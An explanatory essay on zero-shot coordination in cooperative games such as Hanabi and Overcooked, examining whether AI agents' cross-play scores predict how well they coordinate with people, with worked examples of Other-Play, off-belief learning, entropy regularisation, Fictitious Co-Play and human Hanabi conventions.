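# Does AI agents' ability to coordinate with each other predict how well they coordinate with people?

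## Conventions, common ground and how compatibility is scored

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of getting an artificial agent to cooperate well with a partner it has never practised with. The partner may be another program or a person, and most research uses games in which all the players share one score. Two programs can play ten thousand games unattended, whereas someone has to recruit human players, teach them the rules and usually pay them. Researchers therefore score most agents by pairing them with other agents and hope the results carry over to people, though how far they do is still disputed.

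A bot for the card game Hanabi shows how skill at coordinating with other AI agents can fail to carry over to people. In the two-player game, each player sees their partner's cards but not their own. The 50 cards come in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the players try to build one stack per colour in ascending order, for at most 25 points. On each turn a player plays a card, discards a card or gives a hint. Each hint uses one of eight information tokens, and discarding a card recovers one. A hint names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. If a player plays a card that fits no stack, the pair loses one of its three shared lives, and the game ends when all three are gone.

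Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tested a leading Hanabi bot that had trained by playing with copies of itself. It averaged 23.99 points with its own copy and 20.99 with bots that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Twenty members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, then played one game each with the bot. These games averaged 9.15 points, and the team lost all three lives in 85 percent of them.

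Private codes are probably part of the trouble. In one family of self-taught bots, Hu and colleagues found an agent that hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while a bot from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Either code works well between copies of the same bot, but a new partner has no way to guess it.

### Conventions and common ground

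Codes like these are conventions, in roughly the sense that the philosopher David Lewis gave the word in 1969. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity in behaviour that solves a recurring coordination problem. Two people who want to have dinner together face such a problem if Luigi's would do as well as Fabio's, provided they both go to the same place. On Lewis's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reproduces, everyone in a population conforms to the regularity and expects everyone else to, and their preferences roughly agree. Each wants everyone to conform as long as nearly everyone does, and would have wanted the same of some alternative regularity if nearly everyone had followed that one instead. All of this must be common knowledge among them. Driving on the right meets this definition, but eating does not, because it has no alternative.

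Philosophers have since disputed almost every clause of this definition. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore reject the requirement of common knowledge, and without it we don't have to assume that a card-playing network has beliefs about its partner's beliefs. For both software and people, we can define a convention more loosely as a regular way of acting or speaking that works because partners expect it of each other, where another way would have worked as well. Cailin O'Connor and others argue that arbitrariness comes in degrees, and Hanabi seems to support this. Its rules almost force players to play a card they know will fit, while reading a hint about blue as "save this card" is entirely optional. Much of human play falls between these extremes, and one of the main disputes is whether an agent could work out that part of play from the rules alone.

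A convention is of little use to partners who cannot tell whether the other follows it. Partners' common ground is what they both know and take each other to know. In *Common Ground*, Stalnaker (2002) models it on common belief, in which everyone in the group believes something, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. The match with belief is not exact, because speakers may also accept something just for the sake of the conversation. Clark (1996), in a chapter also called *Common Ground*, had already objected that no mind could hold the endless series of beliefs that earlier accounts of this kind required, and had focused instead on the evidence that partners share. Suppose a father and son both think the father will be home at six, but each relies on a note the other has not read. They hold the same belief, but neither has good reason to treat it as mutual.

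Clark divides common ground by its source. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same group. Two strangers who discover that they both love classical music can immediately assume that they share a lot of knowledge about Mozart and that they both know the word "fermata". Personal common ground comes from what two people have seen, done or said together, and couples use it to build private vocabularies. People quickly work out which groups a stranger belongs to. In an experiment by Ellen Isaacs and Clark, one person told another how to arrange sixteen postcards of New York landmarks. After two postcards, the participants could tell New Yorkers from outsiders 85 percent of the time.

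Conventions divide in much the same way. A community convention is shared by a population before two of its members meet, such as the hint system that players publish on a popular Hanabi website. A conceptual pact is a temporary agreement between two particular partners on how to describe and think of an object. Ibarra and Tanenhaus (2016) credit the idea to Brennan and Clark.

Many AI papers use "convention" for both community conventions and pacts between particular partners. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, point out that several studies of language models use the word for what psychologists would call a pact. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, use it both for a rulebook that Hanabi players agree on beforehand and for habits that two agents form after play begins. The two require different abilities,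 because an agent can learn a community convention before it meets its partner but has to build a pact with that partner.

Psychologists often study pacts with tangrams, abstract silhouettes that have no settled names. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, both partners see a board of 20 pieces, but only the director knows which one is the target. The director describes it, and the matcher tries to pick it out. A correct choice earns a point, and the two then swap roles. A wrong choice loses two points, and the round continues until the matcher finds the target. Each piece comes up about four times in a session between people, so partners can reuse and shorten their earlier descriptions. For example, "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" can become "the dinosaur".

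### Self-play and cross-play

Reinforcement learning improves an agent by trial and reward, and in a cooperative game the agent needs somebody to practise with. In self-play, that partner is a copy of itself. The self-play score is what the agent earns with such a copy. Cross-play pairs agents that trained separately, and the cross-play score is the average result. For two players, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, give the formula

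J_XP(π₁, π₂) = ½ [ J(π₁ first, π₂ second) + J(π₂ first, π₁ second) ]

Here π₁ and π₂ are the strategies that two training runs produced, J is the expected score of a game, and "first" and "second" are the two players' seats. The formula averages over both seatings because an agent may play one seat better than the other. With a dozen runs, researchers usually record the scores for every pairing in a grid. The diagonal holds the self-play scores, and the mean of the other cells is the cross-play score.

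Forkel and colleagues use a small game to show how the two scores can differ. Both players simultaneously choose one of three moves, and both receive the number in the resulting cell. The letters are only for convenience, since the moves have no labels that the players could agree on.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Play A** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Play B** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
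| **Play C** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play has two best solutions here: both players always choose A, or both always choose B. Either way they earn 2. Neither choice is better than the other, so a training run settles on one by chance. An A-player and a B-player earn −2 together whichever way they are seated, so the formula gives ½(−2 − 2) = −2. In a large population with as many A-players as B-players, half the pairings earn 2 and half earn −2, for an average of 0. A player who always chooses C earns 1 with anybody. C-players therefore score lower than the others in self-play (1 against 2) but higher in cross-play (1 against 0). Several training methods are designed to push agents towards moves like C.

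If a person from a country where everyone plays A joins the game, the C-player earns 1 with them, as its cross-play score would suggest. An A-player earns 2 and is the better partner, which the cross-play average would not have shown. The mismatch would be larger if a quirk in the code led every run of a training method to B. Its agents would earn 2 in self-play, 2 in cross-play and −2 with the person. The Hanabi bot that scored 20.99 with closely related bots and 9.15 with the board game club may have had a similar problem.

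The example also assumes a single round. Over several rounds, a person who has just lost two points with a B-player may well try B.

### Test partners and outcomes

Several kinds of test partner fall between a copy of the agent and a person. The most similar to a copy is an agent trained by the same method with a different seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. Researchers call this inter-seed cross-play. Inter-algorithm cross-play uses more distant partners, agents trained by different methods.

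An agent can coordinate well with agents trained the same way from other random seeds but badly with a mixed pool of agents. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, measured both for a set of Hanabi agents. One agent, trained by off-belief learning, a method that fixes in advance how an agent interprets its partner's past moves, averaged 23.93 with other seeds and 13.54 across the pool. Another, trained with the method of Hu and colleagues, scored lower with other seeds, at 23.00, but higher in the pool, at 16.40. Which agent coordinates better therefore depends on its partners, even when they are all machines. It also depends on how the pool was chosen, since a different pool would have given different averages.

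The next grade is a human proxy, a program trained on records of human play and used in place of a person. Carroll, Shah and Ho (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested agents with one in a task based on the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a cramped kitchen, where they fetch ingredients, fill pots and deliver as many soups as they can before time runs out. Both can see the whole kitchen, so the difficulty lies in dividing the work and keeping out of each other's way. Agents trained by self-play did very well with themselves, but with the proxy they did significantly worse than agents designed to play with it. A proxy reproduces the average habits in its records, but it may not adapt to an unusual partner over an hour, as a person might.

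Testing with live people is the last and most expensive step, and most studies stop much earlier. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) covers most of this range in one study. It paired Overcooked agents with agents trained by the same method from other random seeds, with a human proxy, and with 73 people recruited online, who played 200 time steps with each agent. Chirra and colleagues say that a high inter-seed score is necessary but not sufficient for cooperating with strangers, and that it is still the field's main measure for comparing methods. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) warn that if people rely on conventions that AI agents do not use, tests among agents may only measure how compatible the agents are with one another.

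When people take part, the obvious measure to record is the team's score, but that depends on the scoring rule. Hu and colleagues let a team that had lost its last life keep its points. Under the strict rule, such a team scores zero. That would have applied to 17 of the 20 games with the self-play bot, and the reported score of 9.15 would have been much lower.

Researchers can also ask people what they thought of their partner. Siu and colleagues had 241 participants play four games of Hanabi with one agent and four with another. The participants rated each agent on teamwork, trust and predictability, among other things, and then said which they preferred. Excluding a bot that moved at random, the correlation between a team's score and its teamwork rating was only 0.20. A study that reports only scores may therefore not show that people would rather not play with an agent again.

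### What "predict" could mean

The most modest claim for cross-play is that a bad score rules out agents that would coordinate poorly with people. Hu and colleagues came to regard high cross-play in Hanabi as a necessary condition for playing well with people. This is more accurate as a claim about training methods than about single agents. A method that produces equal numbers of A-players and B-players has a cross-play score of 0 in the three-move game, yet any one of its A-players would be an ideal partner for a person who plays A. But a developer who has never met that person cannot know which agent to send.

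A stronger claim is that cross-play ranks agents correctly, so the agent with the highest score is also the best partner for people. This could be true even if every agent scored ten points lower with a human. A still stronger claim is that cross-play scores can be used to predict scores with people. That would require the drop in score to be known and fairly steady, and it can be large, as the fall from 20.99 to 9.15 shows.

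A single correlation can blur the difference between ruling out bad agents and ranking the rest. In Siu and colleagues' data, the correlation between an agent's self-play score and people's teamwork ratings was 0.45 with the random bot included and 0.17 without it. Much of the apparent predictive power came from telling the random bot apart from the other agents, which a developer could have done without an experiment.

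### Three positions

Researchers who disagree about the value of machine-to-machine scores tend towards three positions, which can be partly combined. The first is that cross-play among AI agents is a reasonable test of readiness for people and is easy to run, because an agent that has given up arbitrary codes should be easier for any stranger to play with. The second is that people bring community conventions that nobody could deduce from the task, so an agent has to learn them from people or be told them. The third is that people make new conventions with each partner as they go, so a good partner must be able to help make them, and a score averaged over agents with fixed habits barely measures that ability.

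## The case for testing with AI partners

Like the A-players and B-players of the previous section, self-play agents do badly with partners they haven't trained with because each training run settles arbitrary choices by chance. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that can avoid a collision by swerving left, swerving right or slowing down. In self-play they learn to swerve, but the side varies between runs, so robots from separate runs crash half the time.

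If robots from separate training runs never crash, they must be relying on something that each could find in the task itself, because they have had no chance to agree on a side. For example, each could learn that slowing down is safe whichever way the other robot turns. A person walking towards one of them could work that out too. The main argument for cross-play is that an agent that works well with unfamiliar agents can do without private codes, and a person is another unfamiliar partner. Treutlein and colleagues treat independent training as a stand-in for the independent decisions people make when they face a coordination problem, and the agents' shared training method as a stand-in for people's common approach to such problems.

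Tests among machines are cheaper and far more precise than tests with people. To score one training method in Hanabi, Hu and colleagues paired 12 agents in every combination for 10,000 games each, a total of 1.44 million. Their test with the board game club produced 40 games. The standard error, a measure of how far an average is likely to be off by chance, was about 1.2 points for each bot in the human games. Reducing it to 0.05 points would take about 12,000 human games per bot. The best recent Hanabi methods differ by about 0.15 points in cross-play, which is too small a difference for a test with a board game club to detect.

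Human tests are also hard to repeat. A person who has played with a bot is no longer new to it, and luck matters because some Hanabi deals are unwinnable. Hu and colleagues therefore had two people play each deck, one with each bot, and varied which bot a person played with first. Tests with trained agents are easier to repeat because anyone can download the agents and run them again. But training them takes a long time. Forkel and colleagues needed more than 40 hours on a graphics processor for a single two-player Hanabi agent.

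Even researchers who intend to test with people use AI partners to decide which agents are worth the expense of a human study. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, chose their agents this way and called unfamiliar AI partners a "cheap proxy" for people. *ZSC-Eval* (2023) found that a well-chosen set of AI partners produced much the same ranking of training methods for Overcooked as human partners did. However, *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that such direct comparisons are rare, and plans one with 100 participants.

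Researchers have developed several ways to train agents that cooperate with strangers. Four are especially influential, and each is based on a different explanation of what goes wrong in self-play.

### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues, who proposed the Other-Play method in 2020, explain it with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. They receive a reward only if they choose the same lever. The reward is 1 each for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play agents learn to choose one of the nine, but nothing distinguishes these from each other, so agents from separate training runs match only one time in nine and receive an average reward of 0.11. Two strangers who both see this problem will choose the tenth lever.

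To get agents to find the odd lever, Other-Play uses the symmetries of the task, which are the ways of relabelling its moves and situations that leave the game unchanged. An agent still trains with a copy of itself, but the copy's strategy goes through a random relabelling first. The agent maximises

J_OP(π) = E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

where π¹ and π² are the strategies of the two players, φ is a relabelling drawn at random from all the symmetries, J is the expected score and E_φ is the average over the draws. If an agent always pulls lever 3, which pays 1, the relabelling sends its copy to any of the nine equal levers, and the average is 0.11. No relabelling can move the lever that pays 0.9, because it has no twin. Always pulling it earns 0.9, so the agent learns to do that.

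In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. The numbers can't be rearranged because players build the stacks in ascending order. In each training game, each player sees the colours through a separate random rearrangement, so one player's blue may be the other's red. A code in which blue means "discard your first card" then stops working, and ordinary reinforcement learning drops it.

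Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to two existing Hanabi bots. All versions scored about 24 in self-play. In cross-play, the simpler bot's score rose from 2.52 to 15.32 and the other's from 17.65 to 22.07. The best Other-Play agent also did better with the board game club, averaging 15.75 points compared with 9.15 for the self-play bot. However, the second bot differed from the simpler one only in an extra training exercise, predicting whether a card is playable. This exercise alone raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 17.65, more than Other-Play alone did, though the exercise has nothing to do with symmetry. Hu and colleagues think the exercise encouraged agents to act on facts and confident predictions.

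Other-Play has two obvious limits. Someone must specify the symmetries, which is difficult in a task less structured than a card game. It also does not prevent private codes that treat all colours alike. For example, one Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

### Off-belief learning

Such codes depend on how a player interprets a partner's moves. In Hanabi, a player who is told that a card is green learns its color. If the partners have agreed to hint only at playable cards, the player also learns that the card is playable, but a stranger may not have made that agreement. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) trains agents to use only the stated fact and ignore anything such an agreement would imply.

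They do this by separating the past from the future. The agent interprets every earlier move as if it came from a fixed strategy π₀, and expects all later moves to come from the strategy it is learning, π₁. Its estimate of how a game will go is

V(h) = E_{s ∼ B₀(h)} [ V₁(s) ]

where h is what the agent has seen so far, B₀(h) is what it would believe about the hidden cards if π₀ had made all the moves, s is one possible state of the game under that belief, and V₁(s) is the expected score if everyone plays π₁ from there. In the basic version, π₀ moves at random. A random player's choice of hint reveals nothing about what the player knows, so only the content of the hint counts. Hu and colleagues call the result a grounded policy, meaning a strategy that relies on facts the game itself reveals and on no conventions.

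A small signalling game shows how this works. Alice sees a pet, which is either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one costs them 10. Alice can switch a light on or off, which is free but has no agreed meaning. She can pay 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or she can end the game for 1 point. Bob can also decline to guess, for half a point. The best move for Alice depends on what she expects of Bob, as these average scores show:

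| Alice's move | Bob knows her light code | Bob treats her move as random | Bob himself moves at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Use the light** | 10 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| **Remove the barrier** | 5 | 5 | −4.83 |
| **End the game** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first column of scores shows self-play agents, which use the light. Half of them take "on" to mean a cat and half a dog, so in cross-play a pair earns either 10 or −10, depending on whether the partners read the light the same way. The middle column shows off-belief learning. Bob learns nothing from the light and declines to guess, but he guesses correctly when he can see the pet, so Alice removes the barrier and the pair earns 5 with any partner trained the same way. The last column shows an older approach, cognitive hierarchies, which begins by training an agent to do its best with a random player. That agent ends the game, since giving up points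 to inform someone who guesses at random would not help.

A level 1 agent ignores its partner's reasons for a move, which wastes information, so Hu and colleagues repeat the process. They use the level 1 strategy as the new π₀, so a level 2 agent interprets past moves as those of a player who shares useful facts and takes good opportunities. If its partner passes up a move that looks good, the level 2 agent infers that the partner knows something against it. In two-player Hanabi, the cross-play score rose from 20.85 at level 1 to 23.76 at level 4. The level 1 score is perhaps the best evidence for the argument from the task, because strangers can earn nearly 21 of 25 points without any conventions.

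Hu and colleagues also prove that for a given π₀ and a fixed amount of randomness in the agent's moves, off-belief learning has exactly one solution, so separate runs should arrive at the same strategy. The proof applies only to games in which players take turns. In the previous section's three-move game, both players move at once and have no past moves to interpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play and can end at A or B. In practice, training errors also build up from level to level, and in the signalling game separate runs diverged at the higher levels.

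The paper concludes that the gains in cross-play "directly translate" to coordination with people. The evidence comes from tests with a bot that imitates human players, rather than with live people. Level 4 agents scored 16.76 with the bot, and Other-Play agents scored 8.55.

### High entropy regularisation

The third method needs neither a list of symmetries nor a theory of what a partner's moves mean. Many reinforcement learning algorithms already give the agent a small bonus for keeping its choices varied, so that it doesn't settle too early on the first thing that works. Entropy measures the variety. It is zero if the agent always makes the same move and highest if all moves are equally likely. At each step, training changes the strategy in the direction

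∇J(π) + α · E[ Σₜ ∇Ent(π at step t) ]

where ∇J(π) is the direction in which the expected score rises fastest, the second term is the direction that makes the agent's choices more varied, and α sets the weight of the bonus. Forkel and colleagues show that the size of α can decide whether separate runs end up compatible.

In the three-move game with a small α, training reaches one of two optima, "always A" or "always B", depending on where it starts. A larger bonus makes both less attractive, and somewhere between α = 1.0 and α = 1.2 they merge into a single optimum, which must treat A and B alike. The agent then still plays all three moves some of the time but prefers C. After training, the experimenters remove the remaining randomness by having the agent always make its most likely move, so it always plays C.

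Forkel and colleagues prove more generally that every cooperative game of the type they consider has some finite α above which training leads to the same strategy from any starting point, and that this strategy respects all the symmetries of the game. Cross-play scores then equal self-play scores. The strategy may still be poor, because a large enough bonus makes every agent play almost at random, and agents that play this way do about as well with each other as with copies of themselves.

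The proof also applies to an idealised learner, which stores separate probabilities for every situation and follows the exact direction of improvement in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper extended the result to learners that take ordinary steps based on noisy estimates. Forkel and colleagues withdrew that extension after finding a mistake in its proof, though they still believe the claim. Neither version covers the neural networks that researchers use in large games.

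In Hanabi the method works remarkably well all the same. These are the average scores of one standard algorithm with a small bonus (α = 0.01) and a larger one (0.05, or 0.08 with five players):

| Players | Self-play, small bonus | Cross-play, small bonus | Self-play, larger bonus | Cross-play, larger bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
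| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With two players, changing one setting raised the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45 out of 25 and barely lowered the self-play score. The previous cross-play record was 24.30, set by a method designed specifically to improve cross-play.

Training with a high bonus fails in some games. Forkel and colleagues vary the signalling game so that ending it earns 1 point for either player and removing the barrier deducts 3. Agents trained with a high bonus then remove the barrier and earn a net 7 points. If removing the barrier deducts 8 points, it would still earn a net 2, but only if Bob reliably names the pet he sees. A high bonus makes Bob too erratic for that, so Alice ends the game for 1 point. Something similar seems to happen in Yokai, a cooperative card game in which players must learn from how their partner moves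 the cards. There the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so high that the agents could hardly learn to play.

### Fictitious Co-Play

The other methods are designed to prevent arbitrary conventions. Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse and colleagues developed for Overcooked, instead exposes an agent to many conventions so that it learns to follow whichever one its partner uses. For example, two cooks who meet in a narrow kitchen can pass on the left or the right, and a good partner notices which side the other prefers.

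Strouse and colleagues trained their agent in two stages. First, they trained 32 self-play agents from different random seeds so that the agents would have different habits. They saved each one before training, when it had reached half its final score, and at the end of training, which produced 96 partners with a wide range of skill. They then trained a new agent to do as well as possible with the whole collection. The 96 partners were no longer learning, so the new agent had to do all the adapting.

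Adding unfinished partners to the finished experts in training more than doubled the number of soups delivered per game with a human proxy, from 4.7 to 10.6. With partners that moved at random, it raised the number from 1.0 to 8.6. Variety in skill thus mattered at least as much as variety in conventions, and the argument about arbitrary choices does not cover skill. The full method also did best with people, in a study with 114 participants.

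Fictitious Co-Play and Other-Play can lead to opposite choices. In the lever game, every partner in a self-play population pulls one of the nine levers with a reward of 1. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the best response is to pull one of those nine too and match now and then. Pulling the lever with a reward of 0.9 would earn nothing with these partners, and is the right choice only with a partner who has also prepared to meet strangers. The success of Fictitious Co-Play also depends on whether the training population includes anyone like the eventual partner, and Strouse and colleagues concede that complicated games may need unrealistically large populations.

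No method in this group works everywhere. Chirra and colleagues compare results from Overcooked V2, a harder version of the cooking game, including a kitchen where the partners have to settle on a convention during play. In that kitchen, Other-Play agents averaged 121 in self-play and −3 with agents trained from other random seeds, while Fictitious Co-Play agents averaged 35 and 6. Programs written by the latest large language models averaged between 155 and 172 there when paired with programs from other runs of the same model.

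### What high cross-play is necessary for

Chirra and colleagues consider high inter-seed cross-play necessary because, if agents from different runs of a training method can't work with each other, they can't be expected to work reliably with anyone else. This is plausible for a method, but a single agent can work well with people even if agents from other runs work badly with it, as the three-move game showed. A developer who tested a hundred self-play agents with people might find such an agent.

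The Hanabi results of Chirra and colleagues are a mild example. Agents trained with a small entropy bonus averaged 15.63 when paired with agents trained from other seeds, and agents trained with a larger bonus averaged 24.43. With bots trained on human games, however, the first group averaged 13.60 and the second 11.64, so at least one agent in the first group must have scored above the second group's average. Finding that agent requires a test with people or a human proxy, which cross-play was supposed to make unnecessary. For a developer who can't run such a test, it is still sensible to require high cross-play scores.

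A low score can also reflect poor execution of a good idea. In 2020, Hu and colleagues tried k-level reasoning, a form of the cognitive hierarchies described above, and listed it among the approaches that had failed to produce high cross-play scores in Hanabi. A year later, the version that they and others built for *Off-Belief Learning* reached a cross-play score of 17.17.

### Agreement on arbitrary answers

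A more serious difficulty is that separately trained agents can agree on a convention that doesn't come from the task, because their shared training method may push them all towards it. In Hanabi, Other-Play agents almost always use number hints to tell a partner to play a card. For *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu and colleagues built a bot that prefers colour hints, by giving it extra reward for them early in training. Other-Play agents averaged 21.77 with each other and 4.05 with this bot. Level 4 off-belief agents lean towards colour hints, and they scored 21.78 with the colour bot and 14.46 with an Other-Play agent. Both methods are supposed to leave only conventions that a sensible partner could work out, and both have high cross-play scores, yet their agents favour different hints.

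Treutlein and colleagues prove that the problem can arise within a single method. They consider a game with two levers and two rounds. In each round the players earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other did. Strangers can only choose at random in the first round, so they match half the time and earn 0 on average. If they fail to match, they choose at random again. If they match, they can either both repeat their move or both switch to the other lever. Either plan then guarantees a point in the second round, so the expected total for the game is ½.

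Other-Play rates the two plans as equally good, and no plan is better. In the experiments, separate runs produced each plan about equally often. But when a repeater meets a switcher, every success in the first round leads to a failure in the second, and the expected total is −½. Hu and colleagues had argued in 2020 that Other-Play was the best possible method for coordinating with strangers, but their argument implicitly assumed that it had only one solution. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that the same flaw explains part of the simpler Other-Play bot's gap of more than 8 points between self-play and cross-play in Hanabi.

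Treutlein and colleagues also propose a remedy. Each developer trains several Other-Play agents, up to 32 in the experiments, and runs their games through a neural network with fixed random weights, which turns each game into a number. The developer keeps the agent with the highest average. Because all developers use the same network, they keep the same kind of agent. Treutlein and colleagues prove that this is an optimal solution to the problem as Hu and colleagues posed it, and in their experiments it brought cross-play scores close to the theoretical maximum.

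They then reject it as a solution to the real problem. I think their reason is the strongest objection to treating cross-play scores as evidence about people.

The random network is itself an arbitrary convention. It could just as well select the switchers, who would then score perfectly in cross-play but lose half a point on average with anyone who repeats a move that has just worked. Treutlein and colleagues would allow only tie-breaks based on a natural principle, such as a preference for the simpler plan, which would favour repeating.

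Sometimes no such principle is available. In another of their games, one player has an extra task in the last round, which distinguishes the two players. Other-Play agents exploit the difference: if the first round fails, one particular player switches levers and the other stays put. It isn't obvious which player should switch, so strangers would do better to choose at random again. An optimal solution to the problem as posed would never do this, because random choice scores lower among agents that break ties the same way. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, similarly object that methods based on symmetry only stop bad conventions from forming. They also train agents to attend to the same conspicuous objects, and report better coordination with unfamiliar partners.

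Treutlein and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which developers may share general ideas about training but no code, settings or random seeds. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested how much this matters. They made 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai by varying the network design and details of the training code, trained eight agents with each, and discarded the 11 versions whose agents played poorly even with themselves. Agents from the same version scored an average of 4.89 together, and agents from different versions scored 4.85. Identical code therefore doesn't fully explain high cross-play scores, at least for this method in this game. But one team wrote all the versions, and every agent still trained with Other-Play, so the result can't rule out a bias in the method itself.

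People differ from all these partners in ways that no change of code can imitate. Hu and colleagues assume that an agent's partner has also prepared to meet strangers, but a person may have spent years playing with the same three friends. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (2024) also criticises the assumption that both partners know exactly which game they are playing and know that the other knows. Two agents trained in the same simulator meet this condition automatically. A person who has misread the rules of Hanabi doesn't meet it, and neither does a partner who can't detect the mistake.

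## The case that human conventions cannot be worked out from the task

An engineer could know everything about cars, roads and the harm crashes do and still not know that people in Japan drive on the left. Since a convention in Lewis's sense always has an alternative, which one a community follows depends on its history. An agent can't work this out by reasoning better about the rules of a task, so it has to learn the convention from people or from records of what they did.

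### Focal points

People can often coordinate even on a problem they have never seen before. Suppose two strangers each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if the numbers match. Random choices would match one time in a hundred, but people often converge on 1, 50 or 100 (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026, *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*). The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points, and they stand out for reasons unrelated to the prize. Precedent can also make a choice stand out. Two friends who once lost each other in a department store and met at the main entrance will probably both go there next time.

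Two Other-Play agents would match only one time in a hundred in the number game. Hu and colleagues note that their method makes no use of the labels on moves, and without labels the hundred numbers are interchangeable. Agents can use labels to form private codes, but people also use labels to coordinate.

An agent that does pay attention to labels may still find the wrong choice natural. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, gave language models the game from the previous section in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and can signal to Bob with a light. In one episode Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that neither code was better, then decided that "on" usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, thought it natural for "on" to mean a dog. When the models were told that their partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 made the safe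 move of removing the barrier in only about 5 percent of cases, down from about 75 percent. Instead, it turned the light on whether it saw a cat or a dog, so its partner couldn't tell from the signal which animal it had seen.

### A population that always plays A

The three-move game from the first section shows what is at stake. Two players who both choose A or both choose B earn 2, an A and a B together earn −2, and any pairing with a C earns 1. Suppose the agents are about to meet people who all follow one convention:

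| Agent | Average with equal numbers of A- and B-players | With people who all play A | With people who all play B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A-player** | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| **B-player** | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| **C-player** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The C-player comes first among the agents but second with either group of people. The scores among agents are the same whichever group the agent will join, so a developer could not work out from them which agent to send.

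Without any information about the people, the C-player is still the sensible choice, since a self-play agent is as likely to lose 2 as to earn 2. But if everyone in the population plays the same way, a developer who watches one person play one round can send an agent that earns 2 every time.

Real populations are less uniform. If a share p of the people play A and the rest play B, an A-player earns on average

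2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2

which is more than the C-player's 1 only if p is above three quarters. A developer who doesn't know p and copies the first person they see will sometimes copy someone from the minority. The average is then 2(2p − 1)², and the convention has to cover about 85 percent of people before copying beats playing safe. How much an agent gains from human data therefore depends on how far people agree among themselves.

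### One hint in Hanabi

The H-Group, a group of online Hanabi players that started in February 2016, wrote its conventions down as the list grew, according to its *About* page. In *The Beginner's Guide*, the H-Group asks newcomers for 60 minutes of reading. It compares playing with the group without understanding the basic hints to people looking for each other "in a dark room". Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) collected more than 147,000 games from the website where the group plays, and report in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* that all of them follow the H-Group's conventions.

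The H-Group's *The Finesse* explains one of these conventions, which gets a player to play a card that nobody has hinted at. Suppose Alice, Bob and Cathy are playing, and the red stack has reached 2. Alice gives Cathy a hint about red, which points out a red 4. In the H-Group's system, a hint normally concerns one card and means either "play this" or "save this", and here it means "play this".

Bob can see that Cathy's card is a 4, which can't be played yet. If Alice has made no mistake, someone must have the red 3. Bob can't see a hinted red 3 in anyone else's hand, so he concludes that he has it himself. None of his cards have been hinted, so by convention it is the leftmost card in his hand. He plays that card, and it is the red 3. Cathy sees him play an unhinted card straight after she receives the hint, works out that her own card must be the red 4, and plays it, so the one hint has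 earned two points.

If Bob doesn't know the system, he learns only that Cathy has a red card, which he could already see, so he may well discard. Cathy then assumes her red card is the 3, and if she plays it, the team loses a life. A newcomer in Alice's seat can do as much damage. If she only wants Cathy to know that the card is red, Bob still plays his leftmost card, whatever it is. A level 1 off-belief agent, which ignores a partner's reasons for a move, would be this kind of newcomer.

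Other players have developed a different system under the same rules. A player called timotree invented Referential Sieve in August 2021. In this system a colour hint tells a player to play the card to the left of the one it points out. *Intro to Referential Sieve* gives an example from the first turn of a two-player game. Bob's cards, from left to right, are a blue 1, a red 3, a yellow 2, a green 4 and another yellow 2. Alice hints red. The result depends on how Bob reads the hint:

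| Bob's reading | What Bob does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Referential Sieve** | Plays the card to the left of the red one | The blue 1 fits |
| **H-Group** | Plays the red card, expecting a red 1 | It is the red 3, and the team loses a life |
| **Literal** | Notes that the card is red | No card played yet |

The H-Group reading follows from the rule in the H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet* that only the oldest unhinted card can receive a "save" hint, since the red 3 isn't the oldest. The systems also have opposite discard rules. H-Group players normally discard their oldest unhinted card, and Referential Sieve players discard their newest. Both systems work well. The two-player H-Group games that Dizdarević and colleagues released average 23.37 points, and *Intro to Referential Sieve* reports that its basic rules are usually enough for a perfect score.

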